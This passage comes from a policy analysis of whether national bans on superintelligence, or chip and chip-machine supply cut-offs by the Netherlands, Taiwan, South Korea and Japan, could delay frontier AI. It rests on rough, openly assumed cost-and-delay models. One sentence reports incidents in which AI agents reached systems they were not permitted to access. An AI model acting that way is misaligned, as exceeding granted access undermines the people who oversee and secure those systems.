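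The United States has already used that agreement to put pressure on Britain, suspending it in December 2025. Press reports attributed the suspension to frustration with Britain's digital services tax, online safety rules and food standards. The digital rules cost American companies some money, while Sobel's bill would close a large part of an American laboratory and threaten its executives with prison. On the other hand, a US government that wants to win the AI race might welcome several hundred of Google's best researchers. Britain would probably face more retaliation if it tried to stop the work from moving than if it allowed the move.

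British output is about £3 trillion a year. The assumptions in this estimate are again invented, except for the investment pledges (spread over four years) and British goods exports to the United States (about £60 billion a year).

| Source of loss | Assumption | Expected cost in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers who leave | 2,000 people who would each have produced £500,000 | 0.03% of output |
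| Cancelled data centres | A quarter of the pledged investment, half of it imported equipment | 0.03% |
| New US tariffs | A 20% chance of losing a tenth of goods exports to the United States | 0.04% |
| Loss of American AI services | A 5% chance of losing services worth 1% of output for a year | 0.05% |
| Total | | 0.15%, or about £4.5 billion |

More than half of the total comes from what the US government might do, which nobody can estimate well. As a share of output, the total is still much smaller than the 1% estimated for an American ban. It leaves out the largest possible loss, that of a superintelligence people could control. Britain would give up such a system even if someone else built it safely, because the draft forbids deploying or operating it. British customers might still be able to use one that ran wholly on servers abroad, depending on how courts interpret the territorial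 rule.

A British ban would gain ten days for £4.5 billion a year, which is somewhat worse than the example that passed the earlier test, where a ban gained two weeks for 0.1% of output. The larger problem is that ten days is too short to do much with, so the case for the ban would have to rest on its influence on other governments.

### How the government answered

More than 70 MPs and peers made this case to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, in a letter of 11 September. According to Stan, they came from several parties and included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. They wanted Burnham to support the bill and to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek an international agreement, starting with a "coalition of the willing".

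Ministers' other statements help explain why the government rejected the bill. The day before Sobel introduced it, Narayan told Parliament that Britain should develop and deploy the most advanced AI rather than watch the next technological revolution happen elsewhere. He added that no country could deal with the risks alone. He was responding to several incidents over the summer in which AI agents had accessed systems they were not supposed to reach. He thought existing security measures and thorough monitoring would almost certainly have prevented these incidents.

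The argument about watching from elsewhere has some force if most of the work would move. No country can act alone, which is why the bill would oblige ministers to seek a treaty. Narayan's point about existing security measures is less reassuring than it sounds, because the measures were available and neither the companies nor the government's own AI Security Institute, which reported one of the incidents, had applied them well enough.

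Ministers have also argued that leadership in AI would make Britain safer. In January, when members of the House of Lords called for an international moratorium, one minister replied that the best protection was to become a global leader in developing and deploying AI (Hersey, 2026, *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push*). This argument makes sense for defending against hackers, but much less for superintelligence if nobody can control it.

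The government has not ruled out other laws. Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government was exploring narrower measures on national security risks. On 23 September, Narayan (2026) told the chair of a Commons committee that he was still considering the full range of interventions. Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that ministers were struggling to agree how far any rules should go.

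The bill's second reading, normally the first debate on a bill's principles, was due on 13 November. MPs appear not to have debated it that day, since Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, describes a debate on 19 November, led by a Plaid Cymru MP, as the first in the Commons chamber on regulating advanced AI. The lack of a debate is weak evidence of what MPs think of the bill, because Sobel introduced it under a procedure that lets backbenchers make a short speech for a new law. Parallel Parliament explains that such bills usually get no further unless they are high on the day's list or nobody objects.

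### Whether a ban would add to British influence

Britain already has influence over AI policy without a ban. It hosted the first global AI safety summit in 2023 and founded the AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models and works with developers before release. According to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, Burnham told MPs on 30 November that the institute had warned him AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. He said conversations with the laboratories had also persuaded him that intervention was needed.

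His response was a plan for a "Manchester Compact", which he wants the G20 to agree during the British presidency. Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists its four aims: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers are open about risks, independent experts can check their work, and AI serves good purposes and stays out of the wrong hands. A ban on superintelligence is not among them. Britain will offer the institute's expertise to other countries, and the institute will publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. Burnham will then host the summit in Manchester in November 2027, according to Barker (2026), in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*

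Britain's G20 presidency gives it a chance to put proposals to the United States and China, the two member governments that matter most. As host, Britain can set the agenda but cannot make either government accept a proposal.

Sobel sees a domestic ban as a first step. In PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, he accepts that his bill might not deliver an international agreement alone, but expects it to make the government confront the threat. He cites Geoffrey Irving, until recently the institute's chief scientific officer, who thinks the world's best plan is not to build superintelligence yet. A government that had closed part of a leading laboratory would also be more credible when it asked others to stop, because it would have made a sacrifice itself.

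A ban could also make the institute's work harder. The institute depends heavily on developers' cooperation, and an American company might share less with a government that had just outlawed its research. The draft could also hamper the institute directly, because its prohibitions bind the government as well as companies, and it does not allow the defence that forbidden work was part of research for another purpose. Testers who build tools to measure a model's hacking ability could end up improving that ability. Parliament could solve this with an explicit exemption for safety testing, and a sensible bill would include one.

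A British ban's influence on other countries could be small and still outweigh its direct effect. In the earlier example, a joint American and Chinese ban gained 16 months after allowing for relocation. If a British ban made a joint ban two percentage points more likely, the expected gain would be about ten days, the same as the direct effect. A five-point increase would gain more than three weeks. But if the British ban caused the institute to lose access to American laboratories and made a joint ban two points less likely, that would cancel the direct gain. Britain therefore escapes the dilemma only if a ban makes its diplomacy more effective, which is plausible but unproven.

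### France, Canada and South Korea

France, Canada and South Korea have their own AI developers, but none is close enough to the frontier for a ban there to delay superintelligence while American and Chinese companies continue. Their bans would matter more if the United States and China both stopped.

France has Mistral, a Paris company that builds general-purpose models, and attracted €109 billion in AI investment pledges around a summit in February 2025. A ban would hurt a company that French governments have promoted as an alternative to American suppliers. Mistral could also move to another EU country without losing its main market, so France would have good reason to want an EU-wide ban. EU membership also gives France some protection, because the EU conducts trade policy for all its members and is harder to coerce than a single country.

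Canada has Cohere, which mainly sells AI to businesses, and strong university research in Toronto and Montreal. It would lose less of its own industry to a ban than Britain would, but it sends about three-quarters of its goods exports to the United States. In June 2025, President Trump broke off trade talks over Canada's digital services tax, and Canada dropped the tax within days. A Canadian government would remember this before passing a law that American developers disliked, although a ban that stopped little American work might not provoke the same reaction.

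South Korea's government chose five teams in 2025 to build national AI models, so a ban would require it to abandon part of its industrial policy. The three-gigawatt site planned for 2028 could make the country a serious destination for developers displaced by bans elsewhere, and a Korean ban would then help by keeping them from moving there. South Korea currently has far more influence over frontier AI through the memory chips it sells than through the models it builds.

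## Countries that supply chips and chip-making machines

Frontier developers depend on a few companies in the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan. None of the four countries has a developer close to the frontier, so banning the development of superintelligence would cost them about as little as it would cost New Zealand, and would stop about as little. (South Korea would pay somewhat more, because it would have to give up its national AI models.)

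These countries could do much more by refusing to supply chips or chip-making machines. Each has a chokepoint, a stage of the chip supply chain that very few firms control and others would find hard to replace. If one of these countries stopped selling, AI development could slow in both the United States and China. But that country would lose export income and might lose American protection.

### How the four countries help to make an AI chip

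American companies such as Nvidia and Google design most AI chips. A factory then builds the chips on a silicon wafer, one layer at a time. For each layer, a machine projects a pattern onto a light-sensitive coating called photoresist, and gases etch the pattern into the material underneath. The whole process takes hundreds of steps and up to six months, according to ASML's *2025 Annual Report*.

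ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print circuit patterns on chips. Finer circuits need light with a shorter wavelength, and only ASML makes machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which factories need to produce the most advanced chips efficiently. ASML also dominates the market for the best older machines, which use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light and are otherwise made only by Nikon of Japan. Dylan explains in *Challenges to Chokepoints* that EUV is hard to copy because it took tens of billions of dollars to develop, its light comes from droplets of tin that a laser heats to 220,000°C, and only the German company Zeiss can make the mirrors.

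Japan is strongest in materials and specialised tools. *Who Owns the AI Chip Buildout?* (2026), an unsigned market analysis whose figures are best treated as rough, puts Japan's share at more than 90% of the photoresist market and 96% of the market for equipment that processes photoresist.

Most of the manufacturing happens in Taiwan, which has more than 78% of the world market for making chips to other companies' designs. South Korea's Samsung is a distant second to Taiwan's TSMC, with about 13% of the world's chip manufacturing, according to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026). Taiwan is even more dominant in AI chips. As of January 2026, 94% of US imports of graphics processors, the most common type of AI chip, came from Taiwan, according to the economics consultancy Chmura.

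South Korea supplies most of the memory used with AI processors. Manufacturers mount stacks of very fast memory beside each processor so that it doesn't have to wait for data. The Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung have about 88% of this market, according to the same unsigned analysis, and Micron of the United States has most of the rest. TSMC then joins the memory to the processor, and other companies, many of them Taiwanese, build the finished chips into servers.

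### How soon a cut-off would slow AI

A supply refusal would leave every existing data centre running, but developers' compute would stop growing or grow more slowly. This would happen quickly if the country withheld finished chips, and much later if it withheld chip-making machines. CNAS found that demand has outgrown production, so large stockpiles are unlikely to help.

A rough model shows how much the timing matters. Suppose that American developers would reach superintelligence in month 24, as in the earlier example, that their compute would otherwise double every year, and that research speed rises with the square root of compute. If their compute stops growing in month m, they finish in month

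F = m + 34.6 × (2^(1 − m/24) − 1)

The number 34.6 is the total work, measured in months of research at the starting speed. The dates in the table's second column are guesses that allow for stocks, manufacturing and installation.

| What stops | When American compute stops growing | When American developers finish | American delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished chips from Taiwan | Month 3 | Month 31.9 | 7.9 months |
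| AI memory from South Korea | Month 6 | Month 29.6 | 5.6 months |
| Dutch servicing of EUV machines, or Japanese photoresist | Month 9 | Month 27.8 | 3.8 months |
| Sales of new EUV machines | It keeps growing, but more slowly from month 18 | Month 24 | A day or two |

Refusing to sell new machines would barely delay superintelligence in this example, where it is two years away. Chipmakers would keep using the machines they already have, and a machine ASML delivered today would not produce AI chips until well into next year. If superintelligence were five years away, the same refusal would delay it by about ten months. A government that expects superintelligence soon therefore has little reason to block new machines.

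Servicing is a more powerful tool. ASML sends engineers to work alongside its machines, and Dylan notes that they learn some repairs only through experience. ASML (2026) reports that servicing and upgrades brought in €8.2 billion in 2025, a quarter of its sales. Without spare parts and engineers, more and more EUV machines would break down. Nobody has tested how fast output would fall, so the estimate of month 9 could easily be wrong by half a year.

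The delays in the table are probably too long, because frontier developers could take compute from other uses. They use only a minority of the world's AI compute, and much of that goes to serving customers. If they rented enough chips and moved enough of their own to research to make up for a year of lost growth, a Taiwanese cut-off would delay them by 1.3 months instead of 7.9, and ordinary users of AI would suffer first.

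The world could also gain less time than American developers lose. In the example, China reaches superintelligence in month 30, so slowing the Americans to month 31.9 gains the world only six months unless China slows down too. It probably would, since its developers also use chips made in Taiwan and memory made in South Korea.

### What the suppliers would lose

| Country | Product | Sales or exports in 2025 | Compared with national output |
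|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | All of ASML's products and services | €32.7 billion | A little under 3% |
| Taiwan | All of TSMC's chips | About $122 billion | About 14% |
| South Korea | All exports of chips | About $173 billion | About 9% |
| Japan | Chip-making equipment | Nearly ¥5 trillion | A little under 1% |

Sales overstate what a product adds to the economy, because part of the money goes to foreign suppliers. ASML spent €16 billion on suppliers in 2024, mostly in the Netherlands and the rest of the EU. If two-thirds of the value of ASML's sales stayed in the Netherlands, losing all those sales would cost the country almost 2% of its output. That is about twice the share estimated for an American ban, and about 20 times the 0.1% in the example that passed the earlier test.

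Refusing to supply only AI chips would be cheaper, but not every supplier could limit its refusal this way. TSMC could, because it knows which chips it is making and for whom. AI processors brought in a little under a fifth of its revenue in 2025, so withholding them would cost Taiwan sales worth about 2.5% of its output, plus the work of assembling servers. South Korea could similarly withhold only the fast memory, which would cost sales worth perhaps 1.7% of its output. ASML and the Japanese chemical companies sell to factories that make AI chips on the same production lines as chips for phones and laptops. They could stop the AI chips only by stopping the others as well, or by trusting chipmakers to keep a promise not to make them.

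Japan is unusual because the product that gives it the most leverage, photoresist, is tiny compared with its economy. The world spends only a few billion dollars a year on photoresist, so giving up those sales would cost Japan less than 0.1% of its output. The resulting chip shortage would cost it far more, because it would also hit Japanese carmakers and electronics companies.

### The export-control talks between the United States and the Netherlands

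The best evidence on whether a supplier can use its position comes from a dispute over sales to China. From 2022 to 2024, American officials pressed the Netherlands to stop ASML from selling DUV machines to Chinese chipmakers. Dylan, who used to lead policy work at Britain's AI Security Institute, spent a few weeks interviewing senior former officials from both governments and coded their answers by theme. He chose ASML because it should be an easy case for finding leverage. If it gives the Dutch government none, other chokepoints probably won't give their governments any either.

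| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The United States restricts exports of 11 types of its own chip-making equipment |
| January 2023 | President Biden raises DUV machines with Prime Minister Rutte, and the two governments reach an unpublished deal |
| June 2023 | The Netherlands requires export licences for ASML's most advanced DUV machines |
| September 2023 | The Netherlands grants licences that let ASML keep shipping to China until January 2024 |
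| October 2023 | The United States claims authority over exports of some older ASML machines |
| January 2024 | The Netherlands revokes licences for some of the advanced machines |
| September 2024 | The Netherlands puts its own controls on the older machines, and the American claim no longer applies to them |
| December 2024 | The United States extends its controls to ASML machines re-exported from third countries |

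At first sight, the Dutch did fairly well. A US official publicly described the October 2022 restrictions, which hurt American equipment makers, as a "down payment" to show allies that America would share the cost. ASML then had months to ship machines, and China's share of its DUV immersion sales rose from 26% in 2022 to 45% in 2023.

The interviews suggest that the two governments had agreed the timetable in advance, so the Dutch did not win the delay. The United States would not have restricted its own exports unless it expected the restrictions to hold back Chinese chipmaking. When American officials discovered how many machines ASML was shipping, they complained, and the Dutch revoked the licences. Several officials regretted not having pushed harder or sooner.

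The former US officials had held back from stronger measures mainly because the Biden administration valued its alliances. Some also feared that foreign companies would respond to such measures by redesigning their products to avoid American parts. None of them mentioned the risk of Dutch retaliation as a reason to wait.

This evidence is useful, but the study is small. Dylan does not give the number of interviews, and former officials may be reluctant to admit that a small ally worried them. The talks also differed from a dispute over a superintelligence ban, because the Americans wanted ASML to sell less and the Dutch gave way. A Dutch government that wanted to slow AI would be refusing to sell machines that the Americans wanted chipmakers to have.

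### How far American law applies to Dutch machines

The United States controls some goods made abroad. American law traditionally applied to a foreign product if American technology made up at least 25% of it. In October 2023 the government cut this threshold to zero for certain lithography machines (van der Lugt, 2024, *Why ASML is the EU's most Important Bargaining Chip*). A separate rule, the foreign direct product rule, covers goods that a foreign company makes using American technology or software. If a Dutch factory uses American software to make a machine, the US Commerce Department can require a licence before that machine goes to China, even if it never passes through the United States.

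ASML can't easily escape the rule. An American subsidiary in San Diego builds the EUV light source, another in California develops tools for finding defects, and ASML has a large research site in Connecticut. Its right to make EUV machines rests partly on a licence from the US Department of Energy. The machines also contain chips designed with American software.

The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would give the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to adopt American restrictions on sales and servicing to Chinese chipmakers (Casteels, 2026, *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control*). If they did not, Washington would apply the foreign direct product rule to any machine with a single American component. The Dutch sent a trade delegation to lobby against the bill but, according to Casteels, applied no pressure of their own.

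These powers only stop exports, so the United States could not use them to order ASML to deliver a machine to TSMC. The United States could respond most directly to a Dutch refusal by withholding the light sources, but then ASML could not build EUV machines for anyone, which would slow AI chip production further. A Dutch government trying to slow production would have much more to fear from tariffs, or from losing American military support and access to American AI.

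### Which suppliers could hold out

Dylan concludes that a middle power, meaning a country with some influence but far less than the United States or China, has real leverage only if it meets three conditions:

- It controls something that the leading power can't easily replace.
- Losing access would cost the leading power more than it would cost the middle power.
- It can withstand retaliation for long enough, both in the same industry and in others.

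The Netherlands easily meets the condition on replacement. It does worse on cost, because ASML would lose income as soon as it stopped selling new machines, while American developers would notice little for a year or more. If ASML also stopped servicing the machines it has already sold, the United States would be hurt sooner, but this would be a much more hostile act.

The Dutch would struggle most with retaliation. guywj's *The Limits of Leverage* lists American finance, cloud services and military protection as areas where the Netherlands is outmatched. Van der Lugt says Washington even used its support for Ukraine as pressure in the talks over DUV machines. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its most advanced models outside the United States, and Casteels reports that Europeans went without them for almost three weeks. The order showed how quickly Washington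 could impose one of the likely penalties, though it was not punishment for a Dutch refusal. EU membership gives the Netherlands some protection from tariffs, as it does France.

China can retaliate too. In 2025, it halted exports of chips made by Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands, after the Dutch government intervened at the company. China agreed to resume the exports after trade talks between Presidents Xi and Trump, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Dutch tech giant ASML posts bumper profits, eyes bright AI future* (2026). China and the United States thus did much to settle a dispute that the Dutch government had started.

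Taiwan could cut off the supply of chips faster than any other supplier country, but it has the least freedom to do so. American companies could not replace its factories for years, although TSMC is building more in Arizona and the US government could keep those running. If Taiwan refused to supply chips, the US would lose far more money than Taiwan, but Taiwan would lose a much larger share of its economy.

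Taiwan relies on the United States for weapons and for possible help against a Chinese attack. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* argues that American dependence on Taiwanese chips gives Washington a reason to care about the island's stability. Withholding the chips would weaken one of the best arguments for defending Taiwan. Taiwan also imports nearly all of its energy. When Pat Gelsinger, a former head of Intel, warned that an interruption could devastate the world economy, Taiwan's economics ministry replied that the supply chain was resilient, according to Focus Taiwan's *MOEA says Taiwan supply chain resilient amid Gelsinger warning* (2026). Even if the ministry is right about a short interruption, Taiwan is poorly placed for a long dispute with its main protector.

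South Korea is easier for the United States to replace, because the American company Micron makes the same kind of memory. Micron could not fill the gap quickly, but higher prices and American subsidies would help it expand. South Korea could bear losing its AI memory sales better than Taiwan could bear losing TSMC's sales. But a wider American response could also hurt South Korea's carmakers and its chip companies' factories in China, which use American equipment. About 28,500 American troops help defend South Korea from North Korea. In 2025, South Korea promised to invest $350 billion in the United States in return for lower tariffs, which suggests that it would not resist American pressure for long.

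Japan comes closest to meeting all three conditions. Photoresist is hard to replace quickly, Japan would lose few direct sales, and it has a larger economy than the other three suppliers combined. But its security also depends on the United States, and its carmakers depend on American customers. A Japanese government could probably hold out longer than a Dutch one, but it would need a much stronger reason than any it has given so far.

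A refusal could still slow AI even if it gave the country no leverage, provided the government cared only about the delay and accepted the punishment. But the refusal would have to last a long time. In the earlier model, a photoresist cut-off that ended after three months might not delay superintelligence at all, because factories would have drawn on their stocks and lost little production.

### Who would be hurt by a cut-off

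Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that China is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in the semiconductor supply as the United States. Its researchers traced chips into the products that contain them using input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other. This matters because a tool maker that buys no chips can still be hurt by a disruption if its suppliers use them. The researchers also modelled a shock in Taiwan and a separation of the American and Chinese economies.

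The 2.7 figure describes whole economies, so it doesn't mean that Chinese AI would slow down 2.7 times as much as American AI. Most of the world's AI compute goes to the United States, and American developers would lose the most new chips if Taiwan stopped deliveries. A Taiwanese refusal could therefore hurt China's economy more than America's but set back American AI plans more than Chinese ones, and both governments would have good reason to be angry.

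South Korea could slow AI in both the United States and China by refusing to sell memory chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the leading Chinese maker of AI chips, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory, that share could drop to around 1% by 2028. A Korean refusal would also hold back Nvidia, which buys much of its memory from South Korea's SK Hynix. If the Netherlands refused to sell new EUV machines, it would affect almost entirely the United States and its suppliers, because the Dutch government withdrew ASML's licence to sell them to China in 2019, before the company had shipped any there.

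The rest of the world would suffer as well. Bloomberg Economics (2026) estimates that a war between the United States and China over Taiwan would cost $10.6 trillion in its first year, or 9.6% of world output, with the loss of chips as a major cause. A refusal to supply AI chips would cost far less, because there would be no fighting and other chips would still be sold. A refusal that stopped all of TSMC's production might cause losses comparable to those from the loss of chips in that scenario. RAND's *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability* describes an exercise in which US officials and companies rehearsed a disruption of Taiwan's chip supply and found generally no good short-term responses.

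### The case that Dutch consent is real leverage

Niclas Poitiers and Tillman Schenk of Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, argue that Europe has leverage because the United States needs Dutch cooperation to keep advanced chip-making machines out of China. Casteels calls the reasoning sound but objects that the Dutch government, not the EU, decides on export licences. The United States can therefore deal with the Dutch government alone, and the Dutch depend on American markets and components more than the United States depends on Dutch consent.

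van der Lugt would fix this by treating the dispute as a European one. She argues that the United States had turned a security question into a trade question when it overruled the Dutch in October 2023, and that the EU should consider its Anti-Coercion Instrument, a law that lets it retaliate against economic pressure. This would make the condition on withstanding retaliation much easier to meet. It would also require other EU members to accept losses for a policy that the Netherlands had chosen.

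Marks argues in *Chokepoints Cut Both Ways* that both great powers rely on supply chains they do not fully control, so every link they depend on gives someone else influence. AEI's *No Gas, No Chips* (2026) considers self-sufficiency in chips unrealistic for the United States. Chatham House, a London think tank, also sees ASML as a source of Dutch bargaining power, and advises countries with such strengths to trade them for guaranteed access to advanced models or compute.

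These arguments are convincing for modest demands. The Dutch complained that American companies could still sell equipment to China while ASML could not, and the United States did restrict its own companies. A supplier might also get a seat at negotiations, access to safety tests, or a rule that buyers must report very large training runs. Washington could agree to such policy changes without giving up much. To make the United States stop its most valuable AI research, the Dutch would need a threat that American officials took seriously, and the officials Dylan interviewed had never worried about one.

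Suppliers acting together would have more influence and would be harder to punish.

### Using a chokepoint speeds up its replacement

Customers who lose a supplier look for another. In July 2019, during a political dispute, Japan tightened its controls on exports to South Korea of three chip-making materials, including photoresist and hydrogen fluoride. Korean factories kept running, and Korean companies developed their own supplies and bought from other countries. By 2022, Japan's share of South Korea's hydrogen fluoride imports had fallen from about 42% to under 10%. Photoresist was harder to replace, and most of it still came from Japan. Japan lifted the controls in 2023, but its hydrogen fluoride makers did not get all of their business back.

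China has responded to American controls in a similar way. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review warns that the controls may reduce Chinese dependence on Western technology, and heise online's *Lithography systems* reports that Chinese companies are gradually making progress with their own machines. Chinese researchers have outlined a way to make extremely advanced chips with DUV machines alone, according to DIGITIMES's *Weekly news roundup* (2026). The method is still far from use in a working factory, and printing fine patterns with DUV takes more steps and wastes more chips. Still, China would put less effort into these alternatives if it could buy EUV machines.

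guywj compares a chokepoint to a bee sting, because a country can use it only once. ASML stays ahead partly by working closely with its best customers and learning from how they use its machines. If it cut them off, it would lose both the money and the knowledge that keep competitors away. Rivals would gain what it lost. ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (2025) makes the same point about American export controls, under which firms in China, the EU, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea could pick up the lost sales.

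The United States faces a similar problem. Edward Fishman of the Council on Foreign Relations argues that overusing economic pressure could erode American power, according to Small Wars Journal's *Economic War Comes of Age* (2026). US officials hesitated to use the foreign direct product rule against the Dutch partly because they feared that allies would redesign their products to avoid American parts. A supplier country therefore has some protection from US pressure when the US government thinks about the long term. The MATCH Act suggests that Congress is less concerned about the long term.

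The risk that other countries will replace ASML's machines matters less if superintelligence is near. EUV took decades to develop, so a Dutch cut-off of servicing could slow AI for years before anyone built an alternative. A government that expected superintelligence within two years might not mind if ASML lost its monopoly in ten. But advocates of a worldwide ban also want to be able to enforce it, which is easier while one company makes every EUV machine and can account for all of them through remote monitoring, as ASML says it does. If the Netherlands acted alone and this led the United States and China to build their own machines, inspectors would later have more factories to find and could no longer rely on one company to account for every machine.

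## How to judge whether other countries would follow

Nearly all the value of a small state's ban would come from what other governments did because of it, and they would have to act soon. In the earlier example, American developers reach superintelligence in month 24, so persuading the US government in month 30 would be too late.

### Putting a number on the follower effect

In that example, a joint American and Chinese ban gains 24 months, an American ban alone gains 6, and a Chinese ban alone gains nothing. The follower effect of any other country's ban, in months, is therefore

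F = 6a + 24j

Here a is the change in the chance that the United States bans superintelligence alone, and j is the change in the chance that both countries ban it. If a is zero, raising j by one percentage point is worth 0.24 months, or about a week. A small state's ban would then have to raise the chance of a joint ban by 25 percentage points to match the six months from an American ban.

Allowing for relocation reduces the value of a point to about five days. A point is also worth only five or six days if the United States was going to pass a ban anyway and the small state's law just persuades China to join, because *a* then falls by as much as *j* rises.

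One small country is very unlikely to produce a 25-point rise. The earlier guesses were a 5% chance of an American ban if China continues and a 20% chance if China stops. Suppose China also has a 3% chance of stopping first and a 10% chance of following an American ban. The chance of a joint ban is then about 1%, so even a one-point rise would roughly double it.

ControlAI's staff are more hopeful. Their earlier estimates imply that each extra point costs about $22 million a year, so a small state's law worth 25 points would achieve more than they expect from a tenfold budget increase.

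Breaking a country's influence into steps makes it harder to overestimate. Suppose a ban in New Zealand has a 50% chance of prompting several similar countries to pass one. Suppose also that their laws would have a 10% chance of persuading a British government that would otherwise have refused, and that a British ban raises the chance of a joint ban by two percentage points, as assumed earlier. Multiplying these gives a tenth of a point, or about 17 hours. Other chains, perhaps through Canada or South Korea, would add to this, but New Zealand would need ten chains as strong as the British one to reach one point.

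A ban also has to pass before it can influence anyone. The chances of passing in this table are guesses, and the delays ignore relocation:

| Ban | Delay if it passes | Assumed chance of passing | Expected delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 7.8 months | 5% | 12 days |
| China | 4.5 months | 3% | 4 days |
| Britain | 25 days | 10% | 2–3 days |
| Small state, worth 0.1 points | 17 hours | 60% | 10 hours |
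| Small state, worth 1 point | 7 days | 60% | 4 days |
| Small state, worth 3 points | 22 days | 60% | 13 days |

The American figure includes 1.8 months for the 10% chance that China follows. The British figure combines ten days of direct delay with two points of influence.

If a small state's ban is worth one point, an American ban would produce nearly three times as much expected delay. The small state's ban would produce more only if it were worth more than about 2.7 points.

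Someone deciding where to campaign should count only how much the campaign would raise the chance of a ban. A modest budget might raise the chance of an American ban from 5% to 5.5%, which is worth 1.2 days. If the same money raised the chance of a small state's ban from 30% to 60%, it would be worth 2.2 days at one point of influence. The small state would be the better choice if its influence were above about half a point, but at a tenth of a point it would be far worse.

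### How one country's law can change another's

Governments copy foreign laws partly because an example saves them work and makes an unusual idea look normal. South Korea was unusually open about following another country in October 2022, when its UN representative said it was giving up destructive anti-satellite missile tests "following the US announcement in April", according to Data Center Dynamics' *UK and South Korea pledge not to conduct anti-satellite weapons tests*. Countries imitate each other most easily when they see themselves as similar, so a ban in New Zealand would probably appeal more to Ireland than to China.

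A first law can show that such a ban is workable. Officials elsewhere could borrow its definitions, learn how companies tried to evade it and see what it cost. New Zealand could write a good definition, but its inspectors would never have to decide whether a frontier laboratory had broken the law. Britain would learn much more from enforcing a ban. A bad law could do harm, because opponents everywhere would cite a definition that accidentally outlawed ordinary software.

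Norms are another route, and small states have more weight here because each has one vote in the UN General Assembly. If enough countries condemned the development of superintelligence, frontier developers might find it harder to recruit staff and raise money. But powerful governments can tolerate disapproval for a long time. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons came into force in 2021, and no nuclear-armed country has joined it.

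Finally, a ban can reassure a rival that is racing partly out of fear, which could matter a lot between the United States and China. If a convincing American ban raised China's chance of following from 10% to 20%, the gain would be 1.8 months, more than seven times the value of a one-point rise in the chance of a joint ban. New Zealand cannot offer this reassurance because nobody fears that it will build superintelligence.

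### What it takes to reassure a rival

A rival will want a reason to believe the promise. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) studies how the United States could convince adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. The paper assumes that the United States has this AI and leaves aside the option of not developing superintelligence, but its analysis of promises is still useful for a ban.

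They distinguish four kinds of cost that can make a promise more believable. The last column gives examples for a ban on superintelligence.

| Kind of cost | When the government pays | Whether its later conduct matters | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | It pays only if it breaks the promise | A public pledge that voters and allies would punish it for breaking |
| Sunk | Now | No | Money spent on closing a training site |
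| Installment | Later, once or repeatedly | No | Yearly spending on inspectors |
| Reducible | Now | It recovers some of the cost if it keeps the promise | Chips held in another country, which can seize them |

A government gives up nothing when its diplomat offers a private assurance, so it can offer one whether or not it is sincere. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 50% chance that a government is sincere. If every government would make the same promise, hearing it leaves the estimate at 50%. If the promise requires giving up so much that only one insincere government in five would make it, while every sincere one still would, the estimate rises to 83%.

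Paying a cost is not always enough, though. In Patell and Guest's model, a state is about to gain overwhelming power, and its rival cannot tell whether it is restrained or aggressive. The rival can start a war before the power shifts, but the war would hurt both sides. If the rival waits, an aggressive state gains V by using its new power.

With tied hands, a state that breaks its promise incurs a penalty m. An aggressive state that values dominance at V gets V − m by breaking the promise and zero by keeping it, so it keeps the promise only if m is at least V. If V is 100 and m is 30, the state breaks its promise.

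A sunk cost doesn't make a promise not to attack credible, however large the cost is. The state has already paid m, so it gets V − m if it attacks and −m if it doesn't, and attacking is still better by V. Paying also doesn't show that the state is restrained, because an aggressive state has even more reason to avoid an early war and would pay the same amount. Installment costs have the same weakness. Reducible costs can work, but only if the state would lose more by attacking than it could gain from dominance.

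Patell and Guest add two difficulties. A penalty that looks enormous today may be trivial to a country that powerful AI has made much richer. A government's intentions can also change, either because new people take office or because the same people are tempted by power they did not expect to have.

A ban on superintelligence avoids part of this problem, because a country can't get overwhelming power from a system it never builds. An aggressive government also loses more than a sincere one by closing a large training site, because it wanted to use the site to win. Closing the site is therefore better evidence of sincerity than an ordinary sunk cost, provided the rival can check that no secret site has replaced it. Patell and Guest call measures that remove an option altogether "foreclosure guarantees", and they think it is extremely difficult to prove that a country has no undisclosed AI.

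Bans are usually most reassuring when the country gives up a lot to adopt them. A country that gives up nothing can still offer a model law or a vote at the UN, but Washington and Beijing learn very little from its ban about whether they can trust each other.

### What happened after earlier first moves

The historical record offers several comparisons, although none involved a technology that governments expected to give its owner overwhelming power.

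| First mover | Share of the activity | Cost | Who followed | Did the activity fall? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark, slave trade, law of 1792 | About 1% | Small | Britain and the United States, largely for their own reasons | Not noticeably |
| Britain, slave trade, 1807 | 52% | Nearly 2% of national income a year for 60 years | Most countries slowly, often under British pressure | By roughly a third at first, and almost completely after 60 years |
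| Powering Past Coal Alliance, 2017 | 4.4% of world coal power capacity by 2019 | Low for most members | Mostly countries with little coal, then a few large users | In many member countries, but world capacity grew |
| United States, destructive anti-satellite missile tests, 2022 | One of four countries that had done them | Almost nothing | 37 countries by January 2025, none of which had done such a test | Tests are too rare to tell |
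| Australia, social media for under-16s, 2025 | Well under 1% of the world's children | Small | Six more countries had bans in force by October 2026 | Little in the first months |

### Pledges from countries with little to give up

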